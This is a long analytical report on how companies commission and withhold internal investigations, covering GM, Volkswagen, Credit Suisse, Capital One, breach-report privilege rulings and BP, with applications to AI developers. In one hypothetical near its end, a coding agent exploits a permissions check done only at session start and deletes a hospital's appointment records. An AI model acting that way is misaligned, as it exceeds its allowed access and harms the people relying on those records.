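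Valukas did not accept that description when questioned under oath two weeks later. He said that his job had been to establish the facts, and that GM's board had to judge whether its executives had met their responsibilities. The transcript, House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), also records an objection to treating ignorance as innocence. Representative Diana DeGette said it was alarming that top executives might not have known about a defect that had killed more than a dozen people. Barra had run global product development from 2011, and for part of that time an executive whom GM brought in to solve the airbag problem reported to her. She testified that he never told her about it. The report described a culture in which bad news did not reach the top, but DeGette complained that it identified no senior leader as responsible for that culture.

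Critics also doubted the firm's independence. White (2014), in *Internal GM report shields top executives for cover-up of deadly car defects*, argued that Jenner & Block's long history of work for GM tainted the inquiry. White was writing for the World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to big companies, but Insurance Journal (2014), a trade publication without that hostility, also called the firm GM's outside counsel.

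The firm's duties during the inquiry were a more serious problem than its past work. GM said publicly that it wanted an "unvarnished" account. But in a sworn court statement, Valukas said GM had retained his firm "to represent New GM's interests" and to advise it on the Justice Department's criminal investigation, among other matters. ("New GM" is the company that emerged from GM's 2009 bankruptcy.) So the same lawyers were writing the public account of GM's conduct and helping to defend GM against possible charges over it. A finding that nobody had deliberately hidden the defect was useful for both purposes.

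The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told Valukas that his report amounted to a corporate defence against criminal charges. Its more specific complaints are harder to dismiss. The group pointed out in *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* that the investigators had interviewed nobody about the 2001 decision to use the weaker of two switch designs. It also said they had ignored 2,004 claims of death and injury that GM itself had reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. Many of those claims may have had nothing to do with the switch, but they were an obvious place to look for early warnings.

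Some gaps were outside the investigators' control. Delphi, which supplied the switch, did not let Valukas interview its staff and gave him only a limited number of documents. It said it no longer had the file on the switch's original approval, and GM could not find a copy. Valukas also wrote to the main lawyers for crash victims to find out whether GM had withheld evidence from them in lawsuits, but none replied. He had to rely on GM's emails and on interviews with GM's own outside lawyers, who had little reason to say they had helped conceal anything.

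### What prosecutors and the compensation fund added

In September 2015 GM reached a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but drop them later if the company meets its terms. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan US Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, GM admitted that it had failed to disclose a safety defect to NHTSA and had misled consumers about it. The company forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor. *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*, a notice by the transport department's inspector general, dates the failure to disclose from spring 2012 to about February 2014. Anthony Foxx, the transportation secretary, said the investigation showed that GM had "actively concealed the truth" (Michigan Public, 2015).

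This is hard to reconcile with "no conspiracy or cover-up", although the two accounts overlap on the basic facts. Valukas had reported that by 2011 GM staff knew of a pattern of airbag failures and knew that the switch might be the cause. But he had found no individual who recognised a safety problem and took steps to hide it, which was his definition of a cover-up. Prosecutors charged the company but no individual employee. A company can break a duty to disclose what its staff collectively know, even if no employee intended to deceive anyone.

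Still, his definition was narrow, and some evidence in his own report is in tension with it. In 2005 GM sent dealers a bulletin about the switch that avoided the word "stalling" because, Valukas found, the company believed customers might associate stalling with a safety problem. The engineers may have sincerely thought those customers would be wrong. A less charitable reader could call the wording concealment, and could do so only because GM had published the report. Valukas was also too generous about GM's dealings with its regulator, NHTSA. He told Congress that the company's legally required disclosures appeared compliant, but added that he would not be the final judge.

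The death count grew much more than the legal findings changed. GM still counted 13 deaths when Valukas testified, and had acknowledged 15 by the time of the settlement. GM's compensation fund, run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015).

Valukas had left it to Feinberg and the courts to decide which crashes the switch had caused, so the gap does not show that he miscounted. GM counted only deaths in which an airbag had failed to inflate. Its 13 deaths included one person from the crash that killed Natasha Weigel but not Weigel herself, because she had been sitting in the back seat. Feinberg's fund was open to anyone whom the faulty switch had seriously harmed. Even so, people who read in June 2014 that a thorough investigation had explained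 a defect linked to 13 deaths did not know that the fund would accept claims for more than nine times as many.

### Why readers could not check the interviews

Crash victims suing GM wanted the material behind the report, especially the lawyers' interview notes. On January 15, 2015, Judge Jesse Furman of the federal court in Manhattan refused to order GM to hand over the notes. Jenner & Block's lawyers had made no recordings or transcripts, so their notes, summaries and memoranda were the only record of what 230 people had told them.

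The victims argued that GM could not have expected confidentiality, since Barra had promised Congress that she would share the report. Furman answered that she had promised to share the findings, not the conversations behind them, and that the lawyers had told each witness the interview was privileged. The victims also argued that the inquiry was a business exercise. Furman accepted that GM wanted to fix its processes and calm a "public relations fiasco", but he followed the D.C. Circuit's reasoning in its KBR decision and held that getting legal advice was one of the inquiry's main purposes. Work-product protection gave GM a second, independent ground for withholding the notes.

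GM had nevertheless given the report itself to Congress, the Justice Department and NHTSA, which posted a copy online. The victims argued this waived protection for everything on the same subject. Under Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a company that voluntarily gives privileged material to a federal agency normally loses protection only for what it handed over. A court can order the company to disclose more if it deliberately used part of the material in a way that misleads its opponents. Furman found that GM had not done this or used the report against its opponents in litigation.

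One page of *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) has five footnotes. Three cite company documents by file number, such as the notice that GM sent to dealers in February 2005. The other two cite only interviews, with the witnesses' names and the dates. One of these two supports a statement about why GM put engineers from different specialities on the same committee. A reader who doubts that statement cannot find out what the witness said, how the lawyer phrased the question or whether another witness disagreed.

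The victims' lawyers had more information than families without a lawsuit, journalists and other carmakers, who had only the report's text. GM agreed to give the lawyers every company document the report cited, including some privileged ones. Furman ordered the company to name everyone the team had interviewed, so the lawyers could question those people under oath. He also left the lawyers free to ask later for the interview notes on any witness who had died or refused to testify. But in August 2015 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York granted most of GM's request to limit the scope and length of the deposition of Valukas, the report's author.

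Furman contrasted GM's inquiry with one by Allied Irish Banks, which hired a non-lawyer consultant to investigate a loss and promptly published the report. The court refused to apply attorney–client privilege to the underlying material because the consultant's terms covered business questions and did not mention legal advice. A company that wants to keep its interview notes secret therefore has a reason to choose a law firm, even when an engineer or a scientist would understand the failure better.

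The ruling also suggests that companies overstate the danger when they refuse to publish a report because they would then have to open all their files, at least in a federal court that applies Rule 502 as Furman did. GM published 315 damaging pages, which the victims could use to plan their cases, but it did not have to hand over its lawyers' notes. The risk of having to open its files is greater for a company that cites its lawyers' favourable findings in its own defence, as OpenAI hoped to do in *Musk v. Altman*.

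In November 2015 Furman rejected a separate attempt to get documents from King & Spalding, another of GM's law firms. According to the ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm doesn't have to turn over notes*, he found probable cause that GM had committed a crime by failing to disclose the defect, but the documents stayed privileged because the victims had not shown that the lawyers created them to further a crime.

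### Volkswagen: the report that never came

In September 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The law firm Jones Day began acting for Volkswagen that month. The firm interviewed more than 700 employees, mainly because of the criminal case in the United States, according to Dispute Resolution Germany's *Federal Constitutional Court Allows Search of Jones Day’s Offices in Volkswagen Case*.

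Volkswagen had said it would publish the findings of the law firm Jones Day. In April 2016 it put off releasing interim results, saying that disclosure would create unacceptable risks while it was negotiating with the US authorities. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three US felony charges and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. A few months later its chairman, Hans Dieter Pötsch, told shareholders that Jones Day had not written a final report and would not write one. He referred them to the statement of facts that Volkswagen had signed as part of the plea, which he said drew on the firm's work. He added that Volkswagen could face further penalties if it published anything that conflicted with that statement.

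The first excuse was reasonable until the criminal settlement was reached, because it would have been reckless for Volkswagen to publish its lawyers' provisional conclusions during negotiations. The second is weaker, because Volkswagen had promised not to contradict the agreed facts, and a report consistent with them would have kept that promise. If Jones Day's findings did conflict with the statement, the public had even more reason to see them. The company's lawyers may have feared that prosecutors would treat small differences in wording as contradictions, but careful editing could have reduced that risk.

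The statement of facts was a partial substitute. It described how engineers concluded that a new diesel engine could not meet US pollution limits and designed software to cheat the test. It also described how employees lied to regulators and how some destroyed documents when they expected an investigation. These admissions deserve more trust than a company's own summary because prosecutors had their own evidence and Volkswagen exposed itself to punishment by agreeing to them.

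But two parties had negotiated the statement to support particular charges, and it covered only what those charges required. It referred to the supervisors involved by letters instead of names and did not settle what Volkswagen's top managers had known. Gardner Business Media's *Court Blocks Use of VW Diesel Evidence Seized in Law Office Raid* reported that Jones Day had cleared the management board while finding evidence of wrongdoing by some other high-level executives, but outsiders have never been able to read the firm's reasons.

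Later cases make that conclusion look less secure. US prosecutors charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, and he denied wrongdoing. In 2023 a Munich court convicted Rupert Stadler, a former management board member and head of the subsidiary Audi, of fraud for letting dealers keep selling rigged cars after the scandal broke. Jones Day may have been right about what the board knew before September 2015, since Stadler's conviction concerned what he did afterwards. Without a report, outsiders cannot tell which period or managers the firm's conclusion covered.

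### How German prosecutors got the files

In March 2017, without waiting for Volkswagen to publish, Munich prosecutors investigating Audi obtained a search order from a local court and seized files and a large quantity of electronic data from Jones Day's Munich office. White & Case's *Federal Constitutional Court draws formal limits* explains that the prosecutors had copied some of the data from servers in Belgium, which the German courts held unlawful because nobody had formally asked Belgium for help. The courts upheld the rest of the seizure.

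Volkswagen, Jones Day and some of the firm's lawyers complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which temporarily barred prosecutors from using the material. On June 27, 2018, the court decided against all of them. In its announcement, *Constitutional complaints relating to the search of a law firm* (Federal Constitutional Court, 2018), the court said it had no constitutional objection to the search or to the decision to keep the documents for examination.

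Two features of the case worked against the complainants. First, the investigation was about Audi, but Jones Day was acting for Volkswagen, so the files did not belong to a suspect's relationship with its own defence lawyers. KPMG Law's *Internal company investigations* (2018) emphasises this point. Second, the Constitutional Court held that Jones Day, as an American firm, could not rely on the German constitutional rights it claimed. *Internal company investigations* warns that the decision put law firms from outside the European Union at a disadvantage.

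The decision means that a company cannot assume its lawyers' files will have the same protection in every country where it keeps them, though it does not give German prosecutors access to every company's internal investigation. An American AI developer whose US law firm stored interview notes in Munich could be in Volkswagen's position after an incident that harmed people in Germany. The public would still gain only indirectly, because prosecutors use such files to decide whom to charge and do not normally publish them.

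### Credit Suisse: two inquiries, one report

Credit Suisse suffered two disasters in March 2021. It first froze about $10 billion of investment funds linked to Greensill Capital, a finance company about to collapse. The bank had sold the funds to clients as low-risk investments. Later that month, Archegos, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, could not pay what it owed on large bets on share prices, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion of its own money. The bank's board commissioned an outside inquiry into each disaster.

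For Archegos, Credit Suisse's board appointed a special committee of four directors, which hired the law firm Paul, Weiss. The investigation did well on technical skill because the firm's advisers included Robert O'Rahilly, a former investment banker and risk manager, according to the report's introduction (Paul, Weiss, 2021). The committee gave the firm 90 days. The investigators conducted more than 80 interviews and collected over 10 million documents, according to Finadium's *Credit Suisse Group publishes the report of the independent external investigation*. Credit Suisse published all 165 pages of the report on July 29, 2021.

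The report was severe, finding "a fundamental failure of management and controls" in the investment bank, particularly in prime services, the unit that lent to hedge funds. Staff had systematically ignored warnings from the bank's own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos*. The bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos days before the collapse. Credit Suisse removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay. As at GM, the investigators found that the most senior managers had not known about the problem. Hetzner (2021), in *Credit Suisse report into $5.5 billion Archegos loss*, described them as ignorant of the bank's exposure until the collapse.

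Because the text was public, specialists could look for what was missing. A Risk.net article, *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, pointed out that US rules required the board or chief executive of each unit trading these contracts to review quarterly reports on its risks. Paul, Weiss had not mentioned the requirement. David Mathers, the bank's chief financial officer, was also chief executive of the two London units that held the Archegos trades. If he had reviewed the reports, he might have alerted the senior risk committee on which he sat. The article showed that the investigators had left out an obvious line of inquiry about one of the bank's top executives, though it did not establish that he had done anything wrong. Nobody could have noticed this omission from a 400-word summary.

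Regulators finished their own investigations in July 2023, after UBS had taken over Credit Suisse. The US Federal Reserve imposed a $268.5 million fine for unsafe management of the risk from Archegos. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Credit Suisse's two London units £87 million, and the Swiss regulator, FINMA, concluded that the bank had seriously and systematically broken financial market law. All three broadly confirmed Paul, Weiss's account that the bank had let one client become far too large and had not acted on warnings.

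The regulators differed from the firm mainly in what they could add. The British regulator examined the London units' legal duties, a subject close to the one Risk.net had found missing, and faulted the units for not dealing properly with concerns it had raised before the loss. Paul, Weiss had found no evidence of fraudulent or illegal activity, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Credit Suisse's Archegos post mortem slams management* (2021). That may have been fair as a finding about crimes by bank staff, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the bank had followed the rules. The lawyers also had no power to obtain evidence from inside Archegos. Prosecutors had that power, and in 2024 a New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud after two former colleagues testified about lying to banks.

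Outsiders had much less information about Greensill. The accounting firm Deloitte and the Swiss law firm Walder Wyss investigated, and the bank gave their report to FINMA. In February 2022 Credit Suisse announced that its board did not intend to publish the report, citing the continuing effort to recover clients' money and the legal complexity of the matter.

The public got an authoritative account a year later, in February 2023, when FINMA found that Credit Suisse had seriously breached its duty to manage risk in its dealings with Greensill. The bank had known little about the debts that the funds were buying. When others raised doubts, it had put their questions to Greensill's founder, Lex Greensill, and relied on his answers. It had also made partly false and overly optimistic statements to FINMA. The regulator opened proceedings against four former managers. Outsiders cannot tell whether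 Deloitte and Walder Wyss had already found these failings in 2021 or had missed them.

### Is there a good case for withholding?

Credit Suisse had a stronger reason than Volkswagen to withhold a report. It was trying to recover money for its clients from borrowers and insurers who disputed what they owed. Publishing a report that described careless checks by the bank would have given an insurer an argument for not paying, and the clients would have borne part of any resulting loss. With Archegos, the bank had lost mostly its own money, and there was little left to recover.

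However, the clients whose money was trapped were also the people most likely to sue Credit Suisse, and the report would have helped them do so. Secrecy served these clients by protecting the recovery of their money, but it also protected the bank against their claims, and the bank's announcement did not separate the two interests. Concern for the recovery would have justified delaying the report or removing passages about particular borrowers, but it does not explain why the bank ruled out publication altogether.

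A commissioned investigator can damage someone's career without giving them a hearing or a chance to question witnesses, and anyone the report wrongly accuses may sue for defamation. At the House hearing, Barra said she did not find DeGiorgio credible, and he was not there to answer. The companies and authorities found ways to limit this harm. NHTSA removed personal details from the copy of the Valukas report that it posted, GM gave Congress the names of the 15 departed employees in confidence, and US prosecutors identified Volkswagen's supervisors only by letters. These methods protect junior staff better than executives, whom readers can often recognise from their job titles, but the public usually most needs to know about executives' decisions.

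These cases also suggest caution about the reports that companies do release. A board usually decides whether to publish after it has learned what the investigators found and how much disclosure would harm the company. The public may therefore see more of the reports that do little harm, such as those that blame a business unit and find that top managers did not know about the problem. The published GM and Credit Suisse reports both fit that description, although they were harsh and largely accurate.

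A promise made beforehand can reduce this problem, but only if someone can enforce it. Volkswagen promised to publish and later decided not to. Barra made her promise in testimony to a congressional committee that was running its own investigation, and eleven weeks later she answered the same committee's questions about the report.

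## Capital One: legal privilege and technical incident reports

The victims suing General Motors wanted the lawyers' notes of what witnesses had said, but after an incident at an AI developer, outsiders would have more use for a technical account of what the system did and why the safeguards failed. The closest precedents are court rulings on the reports that security specialists write after data breaches. The best-known ruling concerns the American bank Capital One. National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute* reports that a 2019 breach at the bank exposed the sensitive data of 106 million applicants.

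### A report the bank had already ordered

In November 2015 Capital One signed a master agreement with the cybersecurity company Mandiant to ensure a quick response to any intrusion. Under a work order dated January 7, 2019, Mandiant would help contain an incident, analyse logs and malicious software, assist with repairs and write a final report. Capital One paid a retainer for this work and classed the retainer as a "business critical" expense.

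Capital One confirmed the breach in July 2019 and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton on July 20. On July 24, the bank, Debevoise and Mandiant signed an agreement for the same services as the January work order, on the same payment terms, but Mandiant would now take instructions from Debevoise and deliver its work to the law firm. An addendum on July 26 added penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Capital One announced the breach on July 29, and the first lawsuit followed the next day.

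Mandiant issued its report on September 4 and sent it to Debevoise, which shared it with the bank's legal department and board. About fifty employees, four federal regulators and the bank's auditor, Ernst & Young, also received copies, according to extracts that the law firm Severson published from the first court ruling. One entry on the distribution list was a general mailbox, and Capital One did not explain who could open it. The bank paid Mandiant from the existing retainer and then from its cybersecurity budget. In December it reclassified the cost as a legal expense.

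The people suing Capital One asked for the report, and the bank claimed work-product protection. Magistrate Judge John Anderson ordered the bank to hand it over on May 26, 2020. Judge Anthony Trenga, of the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia, upheld the order on June 25.

### Would Mandiant have written it anyway?

The court asked two questions, and Capital One had to satisfy it on both:

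1. Was litigation a real likelihood, and not just a possibility, when Mandiant wrote the report?
2. Without that litigation, would Mandiant still have written the report in essentially the same form? If so, work-product protection does not apply.

Capital One easily passed the first part, since any bank that loses so much personal data can expect lawsuits. It failed the second because it had already contracted for the same work before the breach. The bank argued that an ordinary business inquiry would have focused on repairs, whereas its lawyers needed to know about causes that affected legal liability. Trenga called this "hollow". The January work order already required Mandiant to investigate the facts needed to determine the cause.

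The distribution list also counted against the bank. Anderson treated the sharing of the report as evidence of why Capital One had wanted it, though he did not rule that sharing it had waived its protection. Staff had used Mandiant's investigation for financial disclosures required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and one employee had received the report for what the bank had recorded as a business need.

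Capital One warned that the ruling was unworkable because companies would either stop keeping specialists on retainer or have to hire unfamiliar ones in an emergency. Trenga replied that they could use different vendors, different scopes of work or separate teams. The bank's complaint still has some merit. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) calls the problem a Catch-22 because a specialist who already knows the company's systems can work faster but is harder to present as a lawyer's assistant. Debevoise was on the losing side of the case, but security specialists make the same point about speed.

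Trenga also ordered Capital One to produce the report under a protective order, which restricts how the recipients may use it. The ruling let the plaintiffs read Mandiant's findings but did not release the report to other banks, security researchers or the public.

### When a second investigation keeps its protection

In August 2020 Anderson reached the opposite result on another report about the same breach. Capital One's board and general counsel had hired the accounting firm PwC to analyse the technical and non-technical root causes. Kohne writes in *Protecting Privilege* that the judge gave weight to the fact that the bank hired PwC only after at least 60 lawsuits had begun. PwC's task was to advise the board on its legal duties and help the legal department prepare a defence. PwC had no earlier contract to do a root-cause analysis.

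More than 150 employees received PwC's report, about three times as many as received Mandiant's, but most of them could not print or forward it. The plaintiffs therefore obtained Mandiant's root-cause analysis but not PwC's, and could not check whether the two agreed.

Companies have tried to get the same protection by running two investigations from the start, following the example of the retailer Target after its 2013 breach. One team investigated so the company could understand and fix the problem, while another informed its lawyers. In 2015 a Minnesota court protected the second team's work.

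Clark Hill, a law firm hacked in September 2017, said it had done the same. It said its usual security company, eSentire, had handled business continuity, while its outside lawyers had hired the consultancy Duff & Phelps to help with litigation. A former client, Guo Wengui, sued over the leak of his confidential information and demanded the Duff & Phelps report. In *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al*, Boasberg (2021) read the report privately and ordered the firm to produce it.

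The judge found little sign of a separate eSentire investigation. Clark Hill could produce no eSentire findings about the cause, and no record of eSentire doing investigative work after September 14. Duff & Phelps arrived shortly before midnight that day. Its report contained pages of security recommendations, and Clark Hill had shared it with IT staff and the FBI. Clark Hill also weakened its own case when Guo asked why the attack had happened. It refused to answer, saying that everything it understood came from its lawyers and their consultants, which, if true, meant that eSentire had not told it the cause.

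Boasberg also rejected attorney–client privilege, although the company-friendly *Kellogg Brown & Root* decision binds his court. Privilege can extend to a consultant, such as an accountant, who puts a client's information into a form the lawyer can use. But the judge concluded that Clark Hill had really wanted Duff & Phelps's cybersecurity expertise. A technical report can therefore be easier to obtain than a lawyer's interview notes from the same investigation.

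Later decisions have mostly followed this approach. In December 2023 a federal court in Washington State refused to protect a consultant's report on a ransomware attack, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Leonard v. McMenamins*. In a 2024 case against Samsung, a New Jersey court found that the company's involvement in its consultants' work and the wide circulation of their analysis undermined its claim that the consultants had only been helping its lawyers.

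The Sixth Circuit's FirstEnergy ruling of October 2025 may change the trend. The full court declined to reconsider it that November, as Bloomberg Law's *Full Sixth Circuit Passes on FirstEnergy Investors' Info Bid* (2025) reported. Four defence lawyers argue in The Legal Intelligencer's *How 'FirstEnergy' Could Shape Privilege Battles in Post-Breach Litigation, Part 3* (2026) that the ruling will help companies protect breach reports that have both legal and business uses. They also read it as letting a company release its final findings without having to disclose the analysis behind them. But FirstEnergy's investigators were law firms looking into bribery, and under the passage the lawyers quote, protection still depends on whether the company would have produced similar material without the threat of litigation. A report promised in a contract signed before the incident could fail that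 test in the Sixth Circuit as well.

### How lawyers changed what investigators write

Courts can order a company to produce only documents that exist. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how lawyers influence what investigators write down. It draws on 69 interviews conducted between 2020 and 2022, including 23 with lawyers who handle breaches and others with forensic investigators, insurers and regulators.

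None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged security firms to write a final report, and about half said they normally told the firms not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Several lawyers blamed the Capital One ruling for this. One said that about three-quarters of cases produced a written report before the ruling and at most a quarter did afterwards.

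The lawyers also edited the reports that investigators did write. One lawyer told investigators not to use adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want a report to say that a particular server was vulnerable. Some lawyers were more willing to ask for a report when the company's security had been good, so a collection of such reports would make breaches look less preventable than they were.

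Recommendations particularly worried lawyers. One feared that a client would receive nine written suggestions, adopt three and then suffer another breach that one of the other six would have prevented. Courts have added to this worry by treating recommendations as a sign that a report served business purposes, as Boasberg did with Clark Hill. Debevoise still advises companies, in its 2026 guidance, to keep repairs out of the scope of the lawyers' investigation. Kohne suggests that companies consider doing without a written report, or having any report focus on "exculpatory factors". This may be sound advice for a defendant, but readers who knew that a company had followed it would have good reason to trust the report less.

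Investigators complained that spoken advice was a poor substitute for written reports. One said that nobody could read 7,000 internet addresses aloud for a client to block, and that the person who heard the advice might soon leave. Technical staff also lost a document they could use to ask management for money. Insurers and regulators often had to rely on telephone calls. One regulator had mostly stopped asking for reports because so few existed, although it said it could usually establish whether a company had broken the law without one.

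### How far to trust the interviews

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what caused it. They found participants through insurers' lists of approved law firms, rankings and personal recommendations, so the sample may not represent the industry. They relied on a note-taker because participants were uncomfortable being recorded. They left out companies' in-house lawyers, who might have described the instructions from the client's side. They sent every participant a summary of the findings to catch mistakes.

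The interviewees had their own interests. Security firms sell reports and follow-up work, and one lawyer dismissed many of their recommendations as marketing. The study did not compare the later security records of companies with and without written reports, so the harm to security is only a plausible inference. The evidence that lawyers discourage written reports is stronger, because the lawyers admitted it themselves and had little to gain by doing so.

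A frontier AI developer might also behave differently from the typical company in the study. The lawyers most opposed to written reports tended to work for firms that handle many small breaches for insurers. Lawyers at elite firms, which a leading AI company would be more likely to hire, were more willing to make exceptions.

Defenders of privilege argue that without it, companies would investigate less or put less in writing. The study supports the second concern, since lawyers said they stopped asking for written reports once courts became less willing to protect them, but it gives little reason to expect fewer investigations. Security assessments done before a breach rarely qualify for privilege, yet most interviewees thought companies still had ample reason to commission them. A company that has just been attacked has an even stronger reason to find the cause, because the attacker may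 return. Weaker privilege therefore seems more likely to lead companies to report findings orally than to stop investigating. Stronger privilege might produce better reports, but outsiders would find them harder to obtain.

### One finding in two documents

In the hypothetical hospital case, a coding agent deleted appointment records after a manager had postponed fixing a known fault. Suppose the agent's software checked permissions only at the start of each session, so the agent could later alter files it should only have been able to read. The company's engineers could record this in a post-mortem, the written review that software teams commonly produce after a failure. Or the company's outside lawyers could hire a security firm to report the same finding to them in a memo.

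| | Engineering post-mortem | Memo commissioned by counsel |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read it? | Engineers, managers and safety staff, and the hospital if the company agrees | The lawyers and whomever they choose, perhaps only the board |
| Who can correct it? | Anyone on the team who knows the software | The security firm and the lawyers, and engineers only if they see a draft |
| Can the hospital demand it in a lawsuit? | Usually | Probably not if a real post-mortem also exists, but quite possibly if the memo replaced it |
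| What else can the hospital demand? | Agent transcripts, system logs, the February warnings and sworn testimony | The same |

Suppose the first draft wrongly states that engineers discovered the fault in April, when two of them had reported it in February. Either engineer could correct the date in the post-mortem, but they might never see the memo, and the company could then repeat the mistake in public without anyone lying. The hospital's lawyers could still find the February warning in the company's messages, but they would need a lawsuit and would have to know what to ask for.

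The post-mortem also has weaknesses, because the engineers who write it may hesitate to say that their own manager postponed the repair. An outside security firm could question the manager more freely. The company would learn most from both a post-mortem and an outside investigation, provided the engineers could check the technical parts of the firm's draft.

### Applying the rulings to AI developers

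Lawyers have begun to discuss privilege for AI companies, mainly in connection with testing. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* describes lawyers taking a hands-on part in red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. OpenAI has claimed in litigation that internal messages about technical issues, including some on "model safety and training", are privileged, according to HaystackID's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*. In the same litigation, the court refused to treat a spreadsheet as privileged merely because lawyers had helped develop it.

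The breach rulings suggest that an AI developer's routine practices strongly affect whether it can keep an incident report privileged. If its safety policy requires a written root-cause analysis after every serious incident, a plaintiff can argue that it would have produced the analysis without any lawsuit. A legal duty to investigate would support the same argument. Privilege could still cover what employees tell the company's lawyers, but a separate technical report would be less likely to be protected.

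OpenAI's arrangement with CrowdStrike after the Hugging Face incident raises the same issue. Retaining security experts to assist counsel is common, and CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. If someone sued over the incident and asked for CrowdStrike's work, a court would probably ask what OpenAI would have had CrowdStrike do if it had not expected litigation.

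### Separate tracks and a protected report

Reed Smith's *Privilege and the post incident investigation* recommends a modest version of the two-track approach. Companies would keep the original evidence, the technical analysis and the legal assessment in separate records, so that they could hand over the facts without the legal advice. The firm warns that separating the records does not allow lawyers to suppress unfavourable findings or failed hypotheses, and that companies must preserve drafts.

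Two full investigations cost more than one, and none of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed recommended them as a way to protect privilege. Target had an unusual reason to run two, because payment-card rules required an investigation by a certified outside investigator and a report to the card industry. Target accepted that its opponents could obtain that report. Without a similar requirement, a company can do little in the unprivileged investigation and leave the substantive work to the lawyers' consultants, as Clark Hill appears to have done.

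The study's more radical proposal is a new privilege for the response to a cyber incident. The incident itself would trigger the privilege, so companies would no longer need to put a lawyer in charge. It would cover discussions among the company's technical staff as well as outside specialists' reports, and the company could share this material with regulators, insurers or business partners without losing protection. Earlier proposals would also have covered security work done before a breach. Schwarcz and colleagues reject that extension because it would hide evidence of carelessness, and because they found little evidence that fear of disclosure was discouraging such work.

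In exchange, companies would have to disclose a standard set of facts about each serious incident. The most ambitious version would also require them to preserve server logs, copies of disks and other evidence through a process separate from their own investigation, and give it to opponents in a lawsuit. Some companies might use automated tools to turn the raw data into a basic report, since many plaintiffs and regulators lack the skill to analyse it. At an AI developer, the equivalent evidence would include complete agent transcripts, alerts from monitoring systems and a working copy of the model.

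This exchange would probably improve what companies and regulators learn, because investigators could write frankly and engineers could correct them. The public would benefit less directly. It would lose the occasional report that a court order now makes public, and would depend on the compulsory disclosures being specific and accurate. The result would also depend heavily on legislators passing both parts together. Companies would have good reason to support the privilege and resist the disclosure, and the privilege alone would leave outsiders with less than they can obtain under the Capital One ruling.

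## BP and Microsoft: company accounts checked by government boards

The people suing Capital One needed a court order to read a technical account of the bank's breach, but the oil company BP and the software company Microsoft voluntarily published accounts of their own incidents. BP did so after a refinery explosion in 2005, and Microsoft after hackers stole US officials' emails in 2023. A government board then investigated each event independently, so outsiders can see where the companies' explanations fell short.

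### BP's account of the explosion

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that helps to make petrol. The liquid in a 164-foot distillation tower, normally less than 10 feet deep, rose to at least 120 feet. Relief valves opened, and the liquid overwhelmed an old vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The escaping vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. All the dead were in or near trailers close to the unit.

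BP immediately set up an investigation team under one of its executives, John Mogford, and in May it released the team's interim findings, the *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005). The team, which included BP's own executives and safety experts, concluded that personnel failures before and during the start-up had led to the explosion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP blames personnel mistakes for refinery explosion* (2005). BP stood by that conclusion when it released the final report in December, saying that its staff's failure to follow procedures had "greatly increased" the consequences, as quoted in EHS Today's *BP* (2005).

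BP publicly emphasized the operators' role in the accident, but its investigators found other causes too. They named four critical factors without which the accident would not have happened, including the placement of the trailers and the design of the vent stack, which the operators on duty had not chosen. The final report also listed underlying system causes, as Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* noted.

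The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents, had already given reasons to doubt that emphasis. In August 2005, during its own investigation, it published early findings in *CSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendation to BP Global Board* (2005). On March 10, managers had signed a work order acknowledging that the tower's level transmitter needed repair, but they put off the repair until after the start-up. Most of the tower's 17 start-ups since April 2000 had produced abnormally high pressures and liquid levels, and nobody had investigated them as near misses. The written procedures were incomplete. They also required operators to control the pressure with a valve that had failed checks before the start-up, so even an operator who followed them exactly would have been relying on faulty equipment.

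### The panel that a regulator asked for

The president appoints the CSB's members and the Senate confirms them. They can recommend changes but cannot fine anyone. In August 2005 they issued the first urgent recommendation in the agency's eight-year history, calling on BP's board to commission and pay for an independent panel on safety management and culture at the company's five US refineries. They considered the management failings at Texas City an imminent hazard that had to be addressed before the final report.

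The recommendation set many of the engagement terms that a company would normally decide for itself. The panel had to have a chair from outside BP, workforce representatives, and experts from fields such as aviation, nuclear energy and the undersea navy. It had to report to BP's workers and the public. The CSB asked BP for a plan within 30 days and wanted all the work done within six to twelve months. The CSB would not sit on the panel but would track BP's progress and report on it publicly.

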